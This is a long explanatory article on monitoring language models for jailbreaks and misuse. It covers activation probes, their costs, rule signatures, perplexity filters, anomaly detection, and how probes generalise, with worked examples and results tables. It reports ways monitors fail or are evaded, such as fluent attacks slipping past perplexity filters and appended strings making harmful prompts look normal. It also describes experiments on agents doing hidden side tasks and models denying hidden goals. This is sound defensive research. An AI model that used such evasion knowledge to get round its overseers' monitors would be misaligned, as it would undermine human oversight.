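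Simko and colleagues added both missing terms. Training aimed to move each harmful activation closer to the average of the new harmful activations than to its original position, while keeping harmless activations near their originals and away from that average. They also trained on activations perturbed to produce harmful answers, as in latent adversarial training. This reduced the success rate of their full-access attacks on Llama-3 from 29% to 5%, measured by the stricter classifier, with almost no loss of general ability. Mistral remained more vulnerable. They warn that trying more attack settings might raise the success rate.

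Attacks transfer more easily between related models when those models represent text in similar ways. AnchorRep, a method by Wertheizer and colleagues, therefore trains a model to represent harmful requests differently from how a second model represents them. The training uses only 30 harmful requests and no attacks, and other terms in the loss keep the model's answers to harmless requests close to its original ones. Across five models, at most 1.1% of transferred attacks succeeded, and none of the answers to harmless requests were gibberish. The change in refusals ranged from a fall of 7.7 percentage points to a rise of 6.2.

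The defended models sometimes answered a harmful request fluently but uselessly, for example by describing an invented device. Wertheizer and colleagues checked apparent jailbreaks by hand and did not count these answers as successes.

AnchorRep did less well when the attacker could work directly on the defended model. It lowered the success rate in 21 of 25 combinations of attack and model, but some attacks with full access still succeeded up to 88% of the time. TAP's success rate against Llama-3 fell from 50% to 42% with the defence. TAP requires only sending messages and reading the replies, so keeping a model's weights secret would not prevent it.

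## How do activation probes work, and what do they add to reading the text?

Unlike a circuit breaker, an activation probe leaves the model unchanged, so a developer can add one to a finished model without retraining it.

### From activations to a score

The simplest type is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant:

> *s* = *w* · *h* + *b*, and *p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*s*</sup>)

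Here *h* is the activation, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is the constant. The second formula turns the score *s* into a probability *p*. To train the probe, a developer runs labelled texts through the model, records the activations, and adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is high for harmful texts and low for harmless ones.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose that *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −1, and that a user's message includes the words "pick this lock":

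| Token | Activation | Calculation | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pick | (1, 2) | 2 − 2 − 1 | −1 | 0.27 |
| this | (2, 2) | 4 − 2 − 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| lock | (3, 1) | 6 − 1 − 1 | 4 | 0.98 |

The activation for "lock" also reflects the words before it, so the same word in "remember to lock the door" would get a different score.

The probe then has to combine the tokens into one score. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, average the activations and score the average. In this example the average is (2, 1.67), which gives a score of 1.33 and a probability of 0.79. A threshold of 0.7 would flag the phrase but 0.9 would not, even though "lock" alone has a probability of 0.98. They also tested probes that multiply activation numbers together, because a linear probe can't detect a property that depends on two numbers in combination. For some models and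 categories of harmful prompt, this raised accuracy by up to 10% over a linear probe.

### Judging an answer as the model writes it

Anthropic's probe runs while Claude is writing, so it can stop an answer partway through. Judging unfinished answers makes training harder because each label applies to a whole exchange and doesn't indicate where the harm begins. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph about chemistry, and only one goes on to discuss a weapon. If training applied the label to every token, the same opening would be labelled harmful once and harmless once, and the probe would learn to give it a 0.5 probability of harm.

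Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to ordinary training, one of which was to average the probe's scores over the last 16 tokens so that one odd token can't cause an alarm. If one token scores 8 and the 15 around it score −2, the average is about −1.4, which lowers the probability from almost 1 to 0.2. In use, the probe instead keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

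They also weight the training loss towards the positions that look most suspicious:

> *L* = Σ *a<sub>t</sub>* *ℓ<sub>t</sub>*, where *a<sub>t</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>t</sub>*/*τ*) / Σ<sub>*u*</sub> exp(*z<sub>u</sub>*/*τ*)

Here *z<sub>t</sub>* is the averaged score at position *t*, *ℓ<sub>t</sub>* is the ordinary loss there, and *a<sub>t</sub>* is the weight that the position receives. The setting *τ*, which was 1 in their main experiments, controls how strongly the loss favours high scores. For an exchange with only three positions, the calculation might look like this:

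| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Weighted loss | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged score | −3 | −1 | 2 | | |
| Weight | 0.6% | 4.7% | 94.6% | | |
| Loss if the exchange is harmful | 3.05 | 1.31 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 1.50 |
| Loss if the exchange is harmless | 0.05 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 2.03 | 0.83 |

The probe receives almost no penalty for treating the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless, but a large one for flagging a single stretch of a harmless exchange. This suits a system in which a single alarm ends the answer.

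The probe combines activations from every layer of the model. Cunningham and colleagues tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to get help with weapons, at a threshold that flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. More succeeded when the probe used fewer layers or left out the averaging or weighting. The probe did better than a very small text classifier and almost as well as one built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The testers had not designed these attacks to fool the probe.

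### What a probe costs

Cunningham and colleagues compare the computation needed by a probe and a separate classifier, using a 27-billion-parameter model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer. The probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each number, or about 377,000 operations per token. The classifier is a language model with 4 billion parameters and performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token. That is about 8 billion operations, about 21,000 times as many as the probe.

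By the same rule, the main model uses about 54 billion operations per token. The small classifier would add about 15%, and the probe less than 0.001%. Copying the activations out of the model also takes a little time. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, measured this on a 7-billion-parameter model and found no detectable delay for one request at a time and a 0.067% delay for eight at once.

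Because a probe takes so little computation, it can check every token of every conversation. Developers often pair it with a slower monitor. Kramár and colleagues, for example, send only uncertain cases to a language model. The main practical drawback is that a developer has to train a new probe for each new model. A company that only sends text to someone else's model can't use a probe, because it has no access to the activations.

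### The argument that activations add nothing

A model calculates its activations from text, which suggests that they can't reveal anything a sufficiently careful reader of the text would miss. Gao gives a short proof. Let *O* be everything the reader can see, and let *A* = *f*(*O*) be the activations. Any rule *h*(*A*) for raising an alarm from the activations is also a rule *h*(*f*(*O*)) for raising an alarm from the text, so the best rule that uses the text must be at least as good as the best rule that uses the activations.

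Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) had made a similar argument about grammar in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. Researchers were training probes on BERT, an early language model, to measure how much it represented about grammar, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. Pimentel and colleagues pointed out that processing data cannot create information. They concluded that BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about a word's grammar as the original sentence, and questioned whether this kind of probing was well grounded. They also wrote that researchers needed a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

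The main reply is that activations can make information easier to extract. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, but most people would still find it useful to have the factors written down. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) formalises this idea by defining information relative to a reader with limited data and possibly mistaken assumptions. It proves that processing can increase the information available to such a reader. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) propose measuring how much a limited reader gains from activations beyond a baseline, such as the words themselves.

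To apply the rule *h*(*f*(*O*)), the ideal reader would have to calculate *f* by running the whole model, which a small text classifier can't do. A probe uses the results of the large model's processing with little extra computation.

In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect prompt injections from the activations at different layers of Qwen3-4B, a small model with 36 layers. When they disguised the injections by replacing letters with similar-looking digits, a classifier on the first layer caught 13.3% of them and one on layer 24 caught them all. The disguised text already contained all the information needed to detect the injections, but the later layer represented it in a form that a simple classifier could use.

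### When the reader doesn't have everything

The proof assumes that the reader has all the text the model was given. An earlier version of Anthropic's system had one classifier for requests and another that received only answers. Some attackers got the model to replace the names of chemicals with harmless words, and the second classifier didn't have the explanation of those words, which was in the request. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with a classifier that processes requests and answers together, and testers then found serious vulnerabilities about half as often per attempt. A probe is less prone to missing this context because the activations for an answer already depend on the request.

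Activations also depend on the model's weights, which don't appear in any transcript. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect statements that a model represents as false. In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one had been trained to have it. The transcripts had the same structure, so a reader couldn't tell from the words which denial was a lie. The probe caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

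This advantage matters more for detecting deception than for detecting jailbreaks. A good enough text classifier could always tell whether an answer explains how to make a nerve agent, because that doesn't depend on which model wrote it.

Probes have only a small measured advantage over text monitors, even for detecting misbehaving agents. Hollinsworth and colleagues told AI agents to carry out a secret task alongside the one the user had asked for. The best probe detected the secret actions with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's visible actions. Part of the difference may come from missing text, because the text monitors weren't given the agent's system prompt, which influences its activations. But the probe took much less compute to run, since the text monitors were large language models.

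### Does a monitor need the original activations?

A probe on a deployed model uses the activations that led to the behaviour in question. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works better than using activations from the same model processing a similar text afterwards, in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*

Four models read stories from an online forum and judged whether each writer was in the wrong. The user added a hint, such as "I think the author is in the wrong", and the monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without it. This task should favour the original activations, because the correct label depends on what that model would do. The monitor was a small trainable addition to the model, rather than a linear probe, and could use the model's activations for the whole conversation.

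They trained one monitor on the original activations and three others on activations that the same model produced from altered versions of the conversation:

- In the paraphrased version, another language model had reworded the story.
- The serialized version kept the exact words but put the whole conversation into a single user message.
- The system-prompted version added an instruction telling the model that it was seeing a replay.

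These were the average AUROCs:

| Monitor | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Serialized | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| System-prompted | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Asking the model, with no training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

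The original activations gave the best result for every model, but they never beat the strongest altered version by more than 0.014. For Gemma 4 12B, their lead over the two versions that kept the exact words was small enough to be due to chance. The gains were similar in a second task, in which two of the models reviewed code that came with an injected instruction to approve it.

The original activations helped more with one group of difficult cases, where rewording the story changed the answer the model gave without a hint. Every monitor did worse on these, and the simple measure of the model's confidence did much worse, with an AUROC up to 0.275 lower than on the other cases.

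All the altered versions still used the same model's activations, so the experiment doesn't compare activations with text. It suggests that most of a probe's value comes from having a capable model process the words, and that little is lost if this happens in a second run. But a second run requires processing the conversation again, while the original activations are already available. The experiment covered only choices between two one-token answers, with the models' reasoning switched off. Oldfield and colleagues warn that longer tasks might give different results.

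### Probes and text classifiers make different mistakes

A probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than a text classifier. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks. If they always miss the same ones, 10% still get past both, but if their mistakes are independent, only 1% do.

Real detectors fall between these extremes. When Cunningham and colleagues compared how their detectors ranked the testers' attacks, the probe agreed less with the small text classifier than the two text classifiers agreed with each other. This is somewhat surprising, because the probe had learned from another text classifier's labels. Fewer attacks succeeded against a weighted average of the probe's and the small text classifier's scores than against either detector alone. Combining the two text classifiers helped much less. The researchers chose the weights using the attacks they tested on, which can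 exaggerate the benefit, but an equally weighted average did almost as well. In Anthropic's production system, the probe contributes 55% of the final score for exchanges that both detectors examine.

Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern with prompt injections. Their layer 24 probe had an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.709 for a publicly available text classifier, although the probe had an advantage because it was trained on their data. Inputs they designed to defeat the probe barely affected the text classifier. Wen and colleagues recommend using the probe alongside other defences.

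The benefit of combining the two kinds of detector varies a lot between tasks. Gao set thresholds meant to keep false alarms at or below 5%, and measured how many positive cases each monitor caught:

| What the monitor predicts | Text | Activations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 37.8% | 50.0% | 64.2% |
| Whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request | 61.3% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
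| Whether an agent will carry out an injected instruction | 5.3% | 5.3% | 2.6% |

The combination clearly beat both of its parts only on high-stakes requests. In that test the text monitor used only words and phrases, while the other two text monitors also used predictions from a 14-billion-parameter language model. The gain may therefore be due as much to the weak text monitor as to the activations. When Gao allowed 10% false alarms, adding activations to the text monitor raised the share of high-stakes requests caught by only 8 percentage points, which could be chance. The last row covers only 38 positive cases, of which the monitors caught two, two and one.

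### Signatures written over activations

Most probes give a single score for a broad category such as cybercrime, which doesn't tell an analyst what set off the alarm. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, propose using activations to detect narrower concepts and then writing rules over them, in the style of Snort. They defined 23 concepts, which they call cognitive elements. Examples include making a threat, posing as a human, and telling someone to send something. Their rule for phishing, in which a scammer tricks people into giving up passwords or other details, is roughly:

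> Refuse if the model is *creating content* AND (*telling someone to click or enter something* OR *telling someone to provide something* OR *discussing personal information*)

An email asking a bank's customers to click a link and confirm their details matches this rule. An honest shop's newsletter that links to its sale could also match, so a rule's precision depends on how carefully its author combines the elements.

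To detect the elements, Rozenfeld and colleagues collected about 300 short texts for each one. They asked the model to think about the element while revising each text, and recorded its activations as it wrote. They then trained a small neural network to recognize the elements from these activations, five tokens at a time. A rule takes effect once the required combination of elements has appeared anywhere in the conversation.

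They tested GAVEL on Mistral-7B with nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, racist content and romance scams. Each had its own harmless conversations on closely related subjects, such as questions about the history of an ethnic group. For comparison, they trained an ordinary activation classifier on examples of each kind of misuse, and also tested Llama Guard 4, Meta's text classifier:

| Detector | Phishing: AUROC | Phishing: false positive rate | Average of nine: AUROC | Average of nine: false positive rate |
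|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.99 | 0% | 0.99 | 0% |
| Ordinary activation classifier | 0.89 | 35% | 0.97 | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.98 | 0% | 0.87 | 3% |

GAVEL caught 95% of the phishing conversations and added less than 1% to the time the model took to write each token. The rules also worked in other languages, although all the training texts were in English. When Rozenfeld and colleagues translated four categories into Spanish and Mandarin, GAVEL caught 86% to 98% of the misuse with false positive rates of at most 2%, whereas a text signature made of English words would have missed nearly all of it.

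These results probably overstate how well GAVEL would work in practice. Rozenfeld and colleagues wrote the rules for the same nine kinds of misuse they tested, and GPT-4.1 generated both the training texts and the test conversations. On 1,000 ordinary conversations from two existing collections, GAVEL flagged 8.8% of those from one and 0.8% of those from the other. Even the lower figure is 16 times the share of real traffic that Anthropic's production system flags.

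GAVEL shows that signatures can match activations as well as text, and it keeps some of the practical advantages that made Snort popular. An analyst can see which elements triggered a rule and which words produced them. They can also write a new rule from existing elements without retraining anything. People can share rules and training texts, though each developer still has to train a detector for their own model.

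Like a Snort rule, a GAVEL rule catches only the kinds of misuse that someone has described. Attackers might also get harmful output without triggering a rule's elements, as in the mimicry attacks on anomaly detectors. Rozenfeld and colleagues think this would be difficult, because a scam that relies on threats has to contain threats, but they left testing this to future work.

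## Can a monitor that knows only normal behaviour catch a new attack?

An anomaly detector, unlike a probe trained on labelled harm, could in principle catch an attack that nobody has thought of. Researchers have tried this on language models by looking for unusual text and, more recently, for unusual activations.

### Improbable text

The simplest detectors use perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model:

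> perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p<sub>t</sub>*)

Here *n* is the number of tokens and *p<sub>t</sub>* is the probability the model gave to token *t*. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Suppose an attacker adds 10 tokens of gibberish, each with a probability of 1 in 5,000, to 90 tokens of ordinary English with a perplexity of 20. The perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 35, but a filter that checks ten tokens at a time will find a window with a perplexity of 5,000.

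*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reports that both kinds of filter caught every prompt produced by GCG's automated search. But the filters let through every request in AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, because those are written in ordinary English and the model itself has to refuse them.

An attacker who knows about the filter can make the search penalize high perplexity. With a small penalty, the attacks almost always got past the whole-prompt filter and sometimes past the windowed one, though fewer of them jailbroke the model.

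Attacks written in fluent language can get past a perplexity filter with no extra effort from the attacker. When Shi and colleagues tried such a filter on Gemini, it worked extremely well against Beam Search's random tokens but poorly against Actor-Critic's readable injections. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested a windowed filter on 12 families of jailbreak, setting it to flag about 5% of real users' harmless prompts. On three of four models, it caught every prompt from SAA, an attack that appends an odd string of characters. Averaged over all 12 families, it caught only 12% to 25% of prompts.

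Harmless text can also be improbable. Shi and colleagues warn that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of attacks and defences, cites Alon and Kamfonas's finding that perplexity alone can produce many false positives.

### Unusual processing

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks at how a model handles an input rather than how odd the input is. A model may process a strange input normally, or behave strangely on an input that looks harmless.

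Paul Christiano illustrated his proposal with the diamond in the vault. The diamond normally looks the same from one camera frame to the next because light keeps reflecting off the same object. If a thief swaps it for a perfect fake between two frames, the pictures don't change, but that explanation no longer holds. A detector that could check the explanation would raise an alarm even if it had never been given an example of a theft.

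Christiano acknowledged that nobody yet had an adequate definition of an explanation for a model's behaviour, or a way to find one automatically. Experiments have therefore flagged cases whose activations are far from those of trusted cases instead, which is easier than checking whether the model reached its output for an unusual reason.

### Measuring distance from normal

The standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance, *D*, which takes into account how much normal activations vary in each direction:

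> *D*² = (*h* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*)

Here *h* is the new activation, *μ* is the average trusted activation, and *Σ* is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the activation varies and which numbers vary together. If the numbers vary independently, the formula squares each number's distance from its average, divides by that number's variance, and adds up the results.

Suppose that activations have two independent numbers, both averaging 0, with variances of 4 and 0.25:

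| Activation | Straight-line distance | Calculation | *D*² | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.83 | 4/4 + 4/0.25 | 17 | 4.12 |
| (4, 0) | 4 | 16/4 + 0/0.25 | 4 | 2 |

The second point is further from the average, but the first is more anomalous, because the first number often reaches 4, which is two standard deviations out, whereas a value of 2 for the second number is four standard deviations out.

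In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones, using numerical summaries from a text encoder. Straight-line distance from the average safe text separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.733. Mahalanobis distance, which also adjusts for how the safe texts vary, raised the AUROC to 0.944.

### The EleutherAI experiment

The most thorough public test of mechanistic anomaly detection is *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), from the research group EleutherAI. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions about arithmetic, city populations, science and other subjects. Each model learned to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob.

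The researchers fitted detectors to the easiest quarter of the questions, using correct answers and four of the Alice-type names. They then tested them on the hardest quarter, with 12 new names of each type. This setup imitates a situation where people can check a model's work only on easy problems and want a warning if the model starts to work differently on hard ones.

These are the average AUROCs across tasks:

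| Detector | Fitted on | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum entropy | Trusted cases and unlabelled test cases | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Best detector using only trusted cases | Trusted cases | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | Trusted cases | 0.816 | 0.741 |

The quantum entropy detector looks for directions in which the test cases vary more than the trusted ones. It had the best results, but it had access to an unlabelled batch of test cases that already contained the anomalies. Johnston and colleagues compare this to collecting anomalies as they arise to improve the detector, which is closer to patching than to catching an attack the first time. The lower two rows are a better guide to how well a monitor would handle a new attack.

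No detector worked across all models and tasks. The average AUROC across detectors ranged from 0.86 to 0.97 on the five arithmetic tasks. On the other five, it ranged from 0.49 to 0.91 for Mistral and from 0.42 to 0.53 for Llama, which is about chance. On three of those five, Llama had not properly learned to answer differently for the two types of name, so there was little to detect. But the detectors also did badly on the population and sentiment tasks, where Llama had learned to do so.

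One of the science task's problems was that, by accident, more than 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true" and more than 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false". Even the normal test cases therefore differed sharply from the trusted ones. Detectors averaged 0.52 on this task for Mistral. The population task had a similar flaw, yet detectors averaged 0.91 on it for the same model, so a large shift of this kind doesn't always ruin detection.

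Using several detectors together would probably not help much. Scores from different activation-based detectors were very highly correlated across tasks and layers. Detectors based on how much each part of the model affected its answer were less similar, but simply combining them with activations brought no improvement.

### Why more names made detection harder

Earlier experiments used only two names. Every trusted case contained "Alice", so a detector could separate the test cases by checking whether "Alice" was missing, without using any information about how the model reached its answer. In the new version, both normal and faulty test cases contain names new to the detector, so an unfamiliar name no longer identifies the faulty ones.

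Johnston and colleagues compared the two versions using Mahalanobis distance on Mistral. On every task except modular addition, the extra names failed to improve detection, and they often made it much worse. The earlier scores had therefore depended partly on a shortcut, like the odd packet counters that helped anomaly detectors in the DARPA data. An anomaly detector responds to any difference between the trusted cases and the new ones, and its training doesn't show it which differences matter.

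The new version may still contain a subtler shortcut. To answer as trained, the models had to represent which type a name belonged to, and a detector could respond to that representation instead of to the faulty reasoning. A real attack would have no such label in the prompt.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) applies the same approach directly to attacks, using a monitor fitted to 200 harmless prompts. The monitor measures how much the activation changes from each layer to the next at the end of a prompt, calculates a Mahalanobis distance for each change, and combines the distances into one score.

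Within each layer, the monitor treats the numbers as independent, because a full covariance matrix for activations of 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million separate entries, far too many to estimate from 200 prompts. It accounts for correlations when combining the layers, since there are only a few dozen of them.

Min and colleagues set the threshold to flag 10% of harmless prompts, but the actual rate was higher. These are the shares flagged in their jailbreak tests:

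| Prompts | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do anything now" jailbreaks | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GCG | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Softer role-play | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Harmful requests with no jailbreak | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
| Harmless prompts | 13% | 16.5% | 17% | 22% |

The monitor caught most jailbreaks without using any examples of them, so the activations of normal prompts contain useful information about attacks. But it would have interrupted between one in eight and one in five harmless users.

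It was also worse at detecting harmful content than at detecting attempts to disguise it. On plainly worded harmful requests its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.94, while LLMScan, a detector trained on labelled examples, scored at least 0.98 on every model. The model's internal processing therefore differed between harmful and harmless requests, but a detector without labels gave that difference too little weight. This is consistent with Sommer and Paxson's doubts about using machine learning to find novelties. LLMScan's task was easier, however, because it was trained on the same kinds of prompt it was tested on.

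Min and colleagues also tested injections hidden in emails and in questions about code, this time fitting the monitor to harmless examples of each task. It caught every injected instruction to do an unrelated but harmless task, and it flagged 13% to 19% of clean inputs. It also caught every piece of malicious code hidden in an email. But when the user's question was itself about code, the monitor on Llama-3 caught only 43% of the malicious code.

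The monitor raised an alarm for scores above 5.57. On one programming question, an injected instruction to reply in a simple cipher scored 16.47, while an injected command that would give an attacker remote control of the computer scored 3.65. The command was far more dangerous, but it looked normal in a conversation about code.

### The gap between unusual and harmful

A harmless request can be unusual because, for example, it is in a language missing from the trusted data, asks about a newly discovered virus, or involves a task the chatbot's developer never expected. The Mahalanobis distance can exaggerate such differences. If every trusted prompt was in English, any direction that represents language will have almost no variance, so a harmless question in Welsh could get a very high score. Adding more languages and topics to the trusted data would reduce these false alarms, but it would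 also make it easier for attackers to look normal.

Ganguly and colleagues make the strongest case for monitors trained only on normal behaviour. They argue that developers should learn what safe use looks like instead of listing harms, and they trained a detector called T3 on about 40,000 safe English prompts. T3 uses three separate text encoders instead of the guarded model's activations. At thresholds that caught 95% of the harmful texts, two versions of T3 flagged 2% to 21% of harmless prompts in six tests on toxic text, often far fewer than specialized safety classifiers. They flagged more harmless prompts in most of the tests on harmful or adversarial prompts, about 16% to 17% with AdvBench and 45% to 88% with five other sets.

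The toxic texts include many social media posts and online comments, while the harmless ones are instructions to an assistant. T3 could have done well partly by distinguishing comments from instructions. Its AUROC stayed close to 0.98 on toxic prompts in 14 languages, but the harmless examples came from the English collection, so the test doesn't measure how often T3 would flag a harmless message in Hindi or Turkish.

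Real users' prompts are more varied than those in curated collections. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with those of 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts and flags the prompt if it departs from the harmless pattern. With its threshold set to flag 5% of the instructions in Dolly, a curated collection, MTK flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real users. Resetting the threshold on real prompts brought that rate back to about 5%, but MTK then detected an average of only 55% to 74% of attacks across the 12 jailbreak families.

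An attack can make a harmful request look more normal to a detector. On Llama-3, the recalibrated detector caught 97% of one set of harmful requests when they had SAA's template but not its string of characters, and 0.7% when the string was added. On this model, malicious reference prompts also ranked lower among the nearest matches for SAA prompts than for harmless prompts. A perplexity filter caught SAA every time on the same model, so obviously strange text can still produce activations that a detector scores as normal.

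Checking a model's reasons, as ARC proposed, would not fully solve the problem. Christiano pointed out that if the trusted data contained no attempted robberies, a detector might flag a clever new defence that kept the diamond safe as readily as camera tampering that hid a theft, because both would be new. He suggested using several sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate, and checking whether their readings share a common cause. A successful defence would affect both readings by keeping the diamond in place, whereas a thief would have to fool each sensor separately. In 2022 this was still an idea that depended on first working out how to find explanations.

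The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the flagged input is handled. Johnston and colleagues suggest using anomaly detection during training to find examples that people should investigate or discard. Losing 15% of harmless training examples may be tolerable, but refusing 15% of harmless users would not be. The researchers think current methods may be good enough for such low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses will probably require better detectors and more realistic tests.

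## Do activation probes work outside their training data?

A probe can be almost perfect on texts that resemble its training examples and still miss most attacks in another format. The change in format is an example of a distribution shift, a difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it is used on. The Gemini study by Kramár and colleagues is a good test of this problem because they deliberately made their test data differ from their training data.

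### How Google DeepMind tested its probes

The probes had to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks, and they learned mostly from short prompts. Of 3,175 training examples, only 41 were attacks spread over several turns of conversation. A separate validation set, also of short prompts, served to choose each probe's threshold and the best of 100 training runs. The test set then added four kinds of attack:

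- **Long inputs** place a harmful request before, after or among large amounts of open-source code. The harmless long inputs average more than 900,000 tokens.
- **Multi-turn attacks** begin with an innocent or ambiguous question and become harmful over several messages.
- **Existing jailbreaks** apply publicly known tricks to harmful requests.
- **Rewritten requests** are stories by Gemini 2.5 Pro that contain a harmful request. A language model checked that the answers were still harmful, in case the rewriting had made a request innocent.

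Of these four, only multi-turn attacks appeared in the training data. Even the ordinary harmless prompts differed, since all of those in the test set were about coding and none of those in the validation set were.

### Why averaging fails on long inputs

The simplest probe scores each token and averages the scores. Suppose that it flags any input with an average above 0, that ordinary tokens score −1, and that one harmful token scores 20. In a ten-token prompt, the average is (20 − 9)/10 = 1.1, so the probe flags it. In a thousand-token prompt, the average is (20 − 999)/1000 = −0.98, almost the same as for a harmless prompt, so the probe misses it. The harmful token still scores 20, but the other 999 tokens outweigh it. A developer won't see this problem in short training prompts.

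The probe could instead use the highest score of any token, or average the scores in each stretch of ten tokens and use the highest average:

| Thousand-token input | Average of all tokens | Highest ten-token average | Highest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token scores −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| One harmful token scores 20 | −0.98 | 1.1 | 20 |
| One harmless token happens to score 5 | −0.99 | −0.4 | 5 |

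Both alternatives catch the harmful token, but the maximum also raises a false alarm in the last row. With the maximum, false alarms become more likely as inputs get longer. Gao gives the probability of at least one false alarm as 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> for a monitor with *n* independent chances to raise one, each with probability *p*. If *p* is 1 in 100,000 per token, that is about 1% for a thousand tokens and more than 99.9% for 900,000. Neighbouring tokens tend to get similar scores, so the real increase would be smaller.

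Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that uses ten-token windows and also learns how much weight each token deserves:

> score = max over *t* of [ Σ *α<sub>j</sub>* *v<sub>j</sub>* / Σ *α<sub>j</sub>* ], with both sums over the ten tokens ending at *t*

Here *v<sub>j</sub>* is a token's score and *α<sub>j</sub>* is its weight. When a harmful token has a high weight, the other nine tokens in its window dilute its score less. An ordinary attention probe uses the same kind of weights but averages over the whole input, where small weights on hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can still add up.

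### The error rates

The table compares five probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified the same inputs by reading the text. The "highest-token probe" is an attention probe that Kramár and colleagues changed after training to take maximum scores.

| | Averaged linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Attention probe trained on long inputs | Highest-token probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
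| **Attacks missed** | | | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.69% | 9.98% | 8.58% | 9.40% | 8.35% | 8.58% |
| Long inputs | 99.13% | 87.88% | 3.03% | 1.34% | 0.0% | 6.06% |
| Existing jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.40% | 2.41% | 3.33% | 0.8% | 8.74% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 63.32% | 35.91% | 26.25% | 29.34% | 2.70% | 13.51% |
| Rewritten requests | 47.56% | 43.39% | 42.46% | 35.50% | 3.94% | 20.65% |
| **Harmless cases flagged** | | | | | | |
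| Ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 1.88% | 0.3% |
| Long inputs | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.23% | 1.17% | 43.97% | 0.7% |
| Conversations about cybersecurity | 8.20% | 3.28% | 11.48% | 4.92% | 70.49% | 19.67% |

The selected probe almost eliminated the long-input failure without training on any long inputs. The highest-token probe missed even fewer attacks of every kind, but it flagged 44% of harmless long inputs, which made it unusable on real traffic.

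Training on long inputs also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Activations for inputs of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the memory of Google's AI chips, so the team had to keep moving data in and out. On separate standard classification tasks with similar training and test data, an ordinary attention probe did as well as the newer designs. The windows therefore seem to help specifically with long inputs rather than improve probes in general.

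The selected probe's reported performance may be slightly inflated, because Kramár and colleagues chose it after comparing designs on the test set. They also warn that many of their results have wide margins of error.

Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half as many multi-turn attacks and rewritten requests as the selected probe. It missed more of the long attacks and existing jailbreaks, flagged more harmless conversations about cybersecurity, and cost more than 10,000 times as much to run. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro raised fewer false alarms than Flash but missed 20.85% of multi-turn attacks and 33.87% of rewritten requests, so both kinds of input are hard for text classifiers too. A co-author of the study argues in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that a language model is usually the better choice for classification, though cost is one reason to use something else.

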